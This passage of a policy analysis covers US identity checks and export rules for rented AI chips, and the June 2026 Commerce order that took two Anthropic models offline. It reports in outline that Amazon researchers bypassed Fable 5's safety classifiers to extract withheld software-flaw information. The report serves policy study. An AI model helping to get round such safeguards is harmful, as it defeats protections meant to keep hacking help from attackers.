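| Network traffic | Volume, timing and the addresses at the other end | Usually the content, because customers encrypt it |

Providers bill by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour), so they always know a job's size. A customer who runs 1,000 chips for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours, which is hard to explain as a hobby project, though a small job could plausibly be one.

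*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require compute providers to check the identity of customers who rent enough computing to develop the most advanced models. Providers can limit or withdraw access to rented chips at any time, which a seller can't do once a chip has shipped. The government would set the threshold with the industry and adjust it as AI changed, and providers would keep records and file reports. Customers below the threshold would not have to prove who they are, so the scheme would do little about a scam that runs on a few chips.

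Providers check small customers' cards to avoid unpaid bills, but that motive gives them no reason to drop a fraudster who pays in full. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cloud companies "operate on economic logic, not national security priorities".

### The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. It was a response to foreign hackers who were renting American servers, attacking American targets from them and moving on before investigators caught up. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Its definition of cloud services was broad enough to include free trials.

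In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to propose that providers report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a training run counted if it took more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Commerce put both ideas into one proposal in January 2024. The department said that hackers' changing methods had made their victims harder to identify, and that attackers might train their own models on machines rented from American providers or foreign resellers (Federal Register, 2024).

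The proposal would have required American providers to determine which customers were foreign, verify their identities, and collect their names, addresses, sources of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the Internet addresses used to reach their accounts. The providers' foreign resellers would have had to do the same. Providers would also have had to certify their programmes to Commerce every year and report large training runs within 15 days. Commerce could also have restricted accounts from particular countries or people. Providers with good programmes against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks, which left some room for voluntary effort.

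Cloud companies, including Amazon, opposed the plan, and the case against it had some merit. Criminals who buy stolen cards can also buy stolen identities, and a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without questioning all of them. The proposal also did not cover American abusers, and identity checks would not have stopped groups such as Storm-2139, which used stolen login keys.

Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and with it the instruction to collect reports on training runs. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still have finalized the identity checks. Despite their faults, these checks were the only federal proposal that would have applied to a foreign scammer renting a handful of chips.

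### Shenzhen University and Megaspeed

In August 2024, Reuters reviewed Chinese tender documents and found that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account to use Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. The university bought the access through a Chinese intermediary for a project the documents did not describe. The United States banned the sale of both chips to China, but the law left cloud providers some choice over remote access.

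The purchase was apparently legal, and Amazon said that it complied with American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. So even if better identity checks had shown Amazon who the final user was, it would have had no legal reason to refuse the sale. Nothing Reuters reported suggests that the university harmed anyone, so a customer whom a government wants to keep out is not necessarily an abuser.

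Much larger Chinese customers rented chips abroad in the same way. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* described ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as having unrestricted access to advanced chips outside China through various cloud companies.

Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, provides computing power to Chinese companies from chips in South-East Asian data centres. American officials also suspect it of sending Nvidia chips on to China, which would violate export controls regardless of the rules on renting chips. According to the official chronology in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. Commerce agents and Singapore's police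 then inspected the company's sites, and the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation that was still open in November 2026.

Nvidia refused to sell to Megaspeed about 17 months before the government acted. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Commerce added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it, in late November 2026. Nvidia's earlier refusal looks like only a limited success for voluntary blocking, because Nvidia acted after investigators had asked for its records, and its refusal didn't bind other sellers or recover chips that Megaspeed already had.

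The government's delay also counts against mandates, because a regulator can have its own reasons for not cutting somebody off. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict the company, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a dispute with China.

Checking Megaspeed properly would have meant finding out who owned it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, traced a complex network of companies connecting Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. That investment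 doesn't establish that Megaspeed has a Chinese parent, but a seller that checked only the Singapore registration would have missed both the investment and any Chinese parent.

Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that by early November 2026 Nvidia had gone further and told its partners to keep 51 per cent of their overseas rentals for customers from outside China. Nvidia can enforce such a rule because its partners depend on it for chips, much as bulk email senders depend on Gmail. But the limit was loose. If it applied to capacity, a data centre with 10,000 chips could still have rented 4,900 to Chinese companies.

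### The licence rule of November 2026

A week later, BIS replaced this private limit with a legal one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the chip itself, rather than declaring that renting one out is an export. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that it will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba.

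According to Morrison Foerster, a volume is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. Data centres that share work over a network as a single system count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting one cluster between two linked buildings. The duty also applies when a data centre first takes on such customers later, even if its owner had nothing to do with the original purchase.

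"Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a company can't protect itself by not asking. The rule also requires "robust due diligence", under which data centres and chip exporters must look into their customers' direct and indirect owners. This is a know-your-customer requirement, although it applies to a much narrower group than the 2024 proposal did. Commerce had already done this on a smaller scale in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made such checks a condition of licences for certain chips sold to China.

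Data centres that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS decides applications case by case. An operator that keeps serving these customers without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which could cut it off from new American chips. A cloud company that has to replace its chips every few years may fear this more than a fine.

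Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, need no licence. BIS says they don't pose the same threat. This exemption is difficult to police, because a provider can't easily see what its chips are computing. ByteDance, for example, runs both recommender systems and language models, and could say that its rented chips run the recommender systems.

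A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. American companies are exempt there if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export rules. This responds to Heim and colleagues' warning that AI work would move to places with looser oversight.

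The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Because it is an interim final rule, companies must obey it while BIS considers changes.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It also reported that Nvidia had told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries and that banks had paused related loans. The rule requires a licence for such shipments but doesn't ban them, so if the reports are right, companies are refusing lawful business to avoid the risk of breaking it.

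### The threshold in chips

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 in its standard server form performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,824. A data centre therefore crosses the 12 million threshold when it rents its 759th H100 to the listed companies. The B200, a newer Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough.

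The table applies this to the Shenzhen purchase and to two Chinese rentals described in *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the hardware company Introl. It also includes a hypothetical scam operation that runs an open-weight model on eight chips. The Shenzhen row assumes $4 per chip-hour, so $28,000 rents about ten chips for a month. The table treats the other two rentals as B200s in a single data centre.

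| Customer | Chips | TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scam operation | 8 H100s | 127,000 | 1% |
| Shenzhen University | About 10 H100s | 158,000 | 1.3% |
| INF Tech, through a data centre in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 83 million | 7 times |
| Tencent, through a Japanese provider | 15,000 Blackwells | 540 million | 45 times |

The rule clearly covers the large Chinese technology companies that had been renting abroad. The university's purchase, the kind of access that had embarrassed Amazon, would still be too small to be covered. A scammer would need nearly a hundred times as many chips, and would have to belong to an organisation from a listed country, so the rule doesn't apply to a fraud ring from Nigeria or Britain, whatever it rents.

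A customer can also stay below the threshold by splitting its orders among providers. Ten unconnected providers could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company without a licence. The company couldn't combine these into one large training run, which needs fast connections between the chips, but it could use them to serve finished models to users or run many smaller experiments.

A single cluster of 758 H100s, which is below the threshold, could repeat the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, in about twelve days at 40 per cent of peak speed. That training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same cluster more than ten years. Such a cluster can therefore do useful work but cannot practically train the strongest models. The threshold is about 130 times lower than the cluster size in Biden's order, though that order required only a report.

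Data centres inside the United States appear to be another gap, because the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. An American cloud company could buy chips for a site in Virginia and rent them to a Chinese customer without moving any chip across a border. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the old position on cloud computing as much narrower now but not entirely gone.

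The rule can't do much about chips that have already left legal channels, because a company that can buy them on the black market doesn't need to rent. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) counts more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. That is roughly a million chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server and cooling.

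### Two bills in Congress

The legal basis for controlling remote access is uncertain because Commerce has traditionally regulated goods in transit. The Biden administration tried to get round this with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which treated the trained model as the export. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule presumed certain cloud services for Chinese customers would result in an unauthorised export of a controlled model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally abolished it.

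The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to export-controlled items. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 13 January 2026, according to Gear Live. The Senate had not voted by the summer, and Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill as pending on 4 December. The bill would let BIS require licences, but BIS would still have to write the rules and decide how small a customer they would cover. It could also let BIS close the apparent gap for data centres in the United States.

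The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would instead protect cloud companies that voluntarily report suspicious customers, much as safe harbours protect companies that block calls. This protection is useful because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer computing services to the public from handing customer records to the government without legal process. The 1986 law makes exceptions for emergencies and for protecting the company's own property, but suspicion of a customer alone may not qualify for either.

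Like other safe harbours, the act would do little about a company that profits from the customers it is invited to report, such as Megaspeed if the suspicions are correct. Someone further up the supply chain would have had to report Megaspeed's customers. Nvidia sold the chips, but chip makers can't see who later logs in to them.

### The Fourth Amendment argument

Some opponents of a mandate argue that it would defeat its own purpose. The Fourth Amendment protects people in the United States from unreasonable searches by the government, but it doesn't restrain private companies, so it doesn't apply when a cloud company searches a customer's files on its own initiative and calls the police. If a law orders the company to search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. The search could then require a warrant, and a judge might exclude evidence found without one, which could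 let a scammer go free.

The argument has good precedents. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to drug tests that private railways gave their workers under federal rules, but upheld the tests as reasonable. Congress seems to have had this risk in mind when it wrote its law on images of child abuse. Online companies must report the images they find, but the law states that it doesn't require them to search. Courts have relied on that provision to treat scanning by companies such as Google as private.

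The argument is much weaker for identity checks. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the duty of American banks to keep customer records. Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, it held that customers have no protected interest in records that belong to the bank. A cloud company's record of who opened and paid for an account looks similar. The November rule also depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing it rents, and it requires nothing from inside the customer's files.

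Later cases set some limits. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police need a warrant for a week of a mobile phone's location records, even though a phone company holds them. Detailed logs of everything a customer's machines did might deserve the same protection. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that punished hotel owners for refusing to show police their guest registers on the spot, because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral official review the demand first. The hotels didn't challenge the duty to keep a register. A cloud mandate could likewise require companies to keep records but let them contest demands for those records.

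Foreign customers may have no Fourth Amendment protection. *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) held that the amendment did not cover a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Because that search took place abroad, the case doesn't settle whether the amendment protects a foreigner's data on a server in the United States. A provider also has to question its American customers to find out which customers are foreign.

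The objection is therefore strongest against laws that require companies to read content to detect abuse. A law requiring model providers to scan conversations for fraud would be harder to defend than one requiring cloud companies to check passports.

Keeping the reports voluntary doesn't completely remove the problem. Some of the railway rules in *Skinner* only permitted tests, but the Court still found government involvement because the government had removed the legal barriers to testing and made clear that it wanted the results. A law that shields cloud companies from lawsuits and invites them to send reports to the authorities would have some of the same features. Protecting reports about accounts and payments would be safer than encouraging companies to search files.

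### Privacy, cost and foreign competitors

Identity checks create risks for honest customers. A provider that collects passports has to store copies that hackers could steal. Some customers also have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a journalist who hosts documents from inside an authoritarian country. Checking only large rentals avoids most of this harm because few individuals rent hundreds of chips, but it also lets small abusers through.

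Large customers have a different objection, that disclosure would give a foreign government details of their business. A critique from Fudan University in Shanghai, written before the November rule, argued that American licensing would force data-centre operators to reveal what a site was for, who was leasing its capacity and even how the models were designed, and called this largely one-way transparency. Fudan is in the country that the controls target, but a Malaysian operator that rents to competing companies has the same worry about handing over its customer list.

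Most of the cost of an identity system is fixed, so small providers pay more per customer. If the staff and software cost $500,000 a year, a provider with a million customers pays 50 cents per customer, while one with 5,000 pays $100. The small provider either raises its prices and loses customers, or checks identities carelessly. The 2024 proposal's exemption for good anti-abuse programmes would probably have helped large companies most, since they already had such programmes.

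The most common objection from industry is that customers will go elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) lists commercial competitiveness among the things that restrictions on remote access put at risk. The objection was strong against the 2024 proposal because it applied only to American providers and their resellers, so a foreign customer who disliked the questions could have rented the same Nvidia chips from a European or Asian company. The November rule applies wherever the chips are, so a data centre in Malaysia with American chips has the same duty whoever owns it.

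That works only while foreign data centres need American chips. China is trying to build its own, and the Institute for Security and Technology found that allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China did not appear to have slowed that effort. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond to the November rule by training their models inside China and running them for users overseas. A data centre that used only Chinese chips could serve those developers without asking the Commerce Department for permission.

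## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

Five months before its compute rule, the Commerce Department used export law directly against a model provider. On 12 June 2026 it required Anthropic to obtain a licence before foreigners could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everybody that evening.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on the Tuesday. Both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, while Fable 5 was for the public. Fable 5's classifiers refuse requests that look like hacking, and Anthropic set them to refuse many harmless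 ones too, as a safety margin.

Within two days, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information about software flaws that the safeguards were meant to withhold. Amazon told Anthropic about this, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

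Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Trump adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. The Next Web's *Anthropic heads to Washington for crisis talks* reported that Anthropic disputes this. Anthropic did argue that the flaw was minor, and the models stayed online until the formal order came.

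The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Amodei phoned Lutnick after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

### Whom the order covered

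Lutnick required a licence for exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that in export law, a foreign person is someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, or a company incorporated elsewhere. Press reports that described an order against all non-US nationals were therefore slightly inaccurate, because a green-card holder in Texas could have kept using Fable 5. If using a model counts as exporting it, the order apparently also barred an American from using Fable 5 in Paris without a licence.

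| User | Licence needed? | What Anthropic would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen at home | No | Citizenship and location |
| Permanent resident in the US | No | Immigration status and location |
| Engineer in California on a work visa | Yes | Immigration status |
| US citizen travelling abroad | Apparently | Location at each use |
| Canadian employee of an American company | Yes | The customer's staff records |
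| Person using another company's app built on Fable 5 | Depends on the person | The app maker's own customers |

Anthropic had no reliable way to establish these facts in real time. The identity checks it had announced days earlier didn't give it every customer's nationality, and a payment card or network address doesn't show citizenship. To comply without cutting off everyone, it would have needed a passport or immigration document from each individual and a way to detect when they went abroad. Customers who reached the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud would have had to give the same information to those companies. Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties, so cutting off everyone was the only safe response that evening. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic could probably have kept serving American organisations that certified the status of their staff.

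On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic then only had to check whether an organisation was on the list, which was easier than the earlier test. A list works for a model with a limited number of approved customers, but it could not restore public access to Fable 5.

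### How serious the threat was

Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. These reasons fit a restriction on foreigners better than the Amazon finding does, because an American criminal could also have used the weakness Amazon found.

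Officials had also lost some trust in Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that the company had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut the firm off when asked. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls, so Amazon's report may have triggered the order but been only part of the reason for it.

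Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws shown in the demonstration minor and previously known, and argued that no provider could meet a standard of perfect safeguards. In later tests, Anthropic found that at least eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. Anthropic also said that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). An administration official told Axios that Anthropic knew someone could get past the safeguards and released the model anyway.

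On 14 June, 54 security professionals asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls, and the number of signatories soon passed 80. They included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos. They argued that rival models had equivalent abilities and that the order took the best tools away from defenders (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had read Amazon's report, thought the government's reaction was far out of proportion to what the report contained.

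The comparison with rival models shows that this bypass gave an attacker little, but not that a better bypass would be equally harmless. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, separated only by safeguards, and an official told Axios that no other company's model had reached that level. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards could therefore matter more than the same flaw in another company's model. Anthropic responded that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a method that broadly unlocked the model's hacking abilities.

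The public evidence favours Anthropic. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He pointed to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, as the office that makes such assessments. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, it is hard to see what finding justified an immediate worldwide order.

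### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. BIS has often sent such letters to stop sales of chip equipment to particular Chinese buyers, though Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country, including allies.

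The larger difficulty is that users of Fable 5 never receive the model. They send requests and get answers, while the model's files stay on the provider's servers. BIS had long treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order assumed a power that the Remote Access Security Act, still pending in Congress, was meant to create. Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers. *Harvard Law Review* found this argument weak, because export rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

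In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic and found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's answers about cyberattacks. A ban on all answers would still need proof that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones. Rozenshtein mainly objected that there was no standard for switching a model off.

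Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, before a ruling could affect users. The November compute rule regulated chips, which avoided the question raised by the suit.

Anthropic did not object to the power itself. Days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to stop working with Anthropic. The Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out earlier in the year over military uses of Claude, so some observers suspected that the government was punishing the company.

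### The terms of return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington within two days, but the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether Anthropic had been given the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and what would get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

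Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique Amazon found more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which continued to affect honest users after access returned. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists the company's commitments in Lutnick's letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

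Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter did not define a breach or give the company a right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### The order as a mandate

Anthropic complied with the order in under five hours, whereas the FCC took six months to cut off the phone carrier Belthrough. Much of the speed came from skipping the steps that took the FCC so long. Kessler said that an "is informed" letter doesn't need the review by other departments that a licence application gets. Customers had no warning and no say in the decision.

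Anthropic said the government had recalled a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That figure probably counts everyone who could have used Fable 5, which had been out for three days. Even 200 million would be more than 17 times the number of accounts Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026. Each person lost one model rather than the whole service. 9to5Mac reported that new sessions ran on the user's default model or Opus 4.8, while open Fable 5 sessions ended in an error and developers had to switch their software to another model.

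Abusers could also have switched to GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, which the order did not cover and which would have done the task in Amazon's report equally well. Anyone who wanted Mythos-level hacking help had no public substitute, but would still have had to defeat Fable 5's other safeguards. The order therefore probably prevented little abuse in those 18 days, though it removed a small chance of something much worse.

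Unlike an account ban, which is based on what a user has done, this order was based on what the model could do, and it restricted access by nationality and location. If Anthropic had been able to comply exactly, a hacker in Ohio would have kept Fable 5, while a hospital's security team in Toronto would have lost it. A foreign spy could still have used an American's account. The new classifier is closer to a conduct rule because it checks each request, regardless of who sends it.

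The export order applied only to Anthropic, but other companies took notice. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) pointed out that an executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for showing advanced models to the government before release and had ruled out mandatory licensing. On 26 June OpenAI, at the government's request, released its new models first to a small group of partners, and called this a short-term step. Asked in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal". Participation was still formally voluntary, but the export order had shown that officials could penalise a company that angered them.

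Some members of Congress wanted a firmer basis for such orders. A House bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down advanced models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Amazon's finding would not have qualified, because it led to no known attack.

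### Amazon's position

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold Anthropic's models through its cloud. It lost money on both the investment and the sales when Fable 5 went offline, which makes its warning more credible than one from a company that only competes with Anthropic. But Amazon also sells OpenAI's models and needs the goodwill of its government customers. Anthropic has confirmed that the report came from Amazon's researchers. The account of Jassy's calls comes from unnamed sources, and Amazon said only that it doesn't share the details of such discussions.

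Jassy may not have wanted the outcome. He told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. Amazon had also told Anthropic first, as intended under the sharing agreements among AI companies. After June, though, a company that finds a flaw in a partner's model has to consider that telling officials may get the model taken off the market, and a rival might see that as an opportunity.

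Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of such flaws. Under Anthropic's proposal, a flaw scores higher if it gives an attacker abilities that existing tools lack, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to use and is easy to find out about. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale is voluntary, and Commerce has not committed to consulting it before sending another letter.
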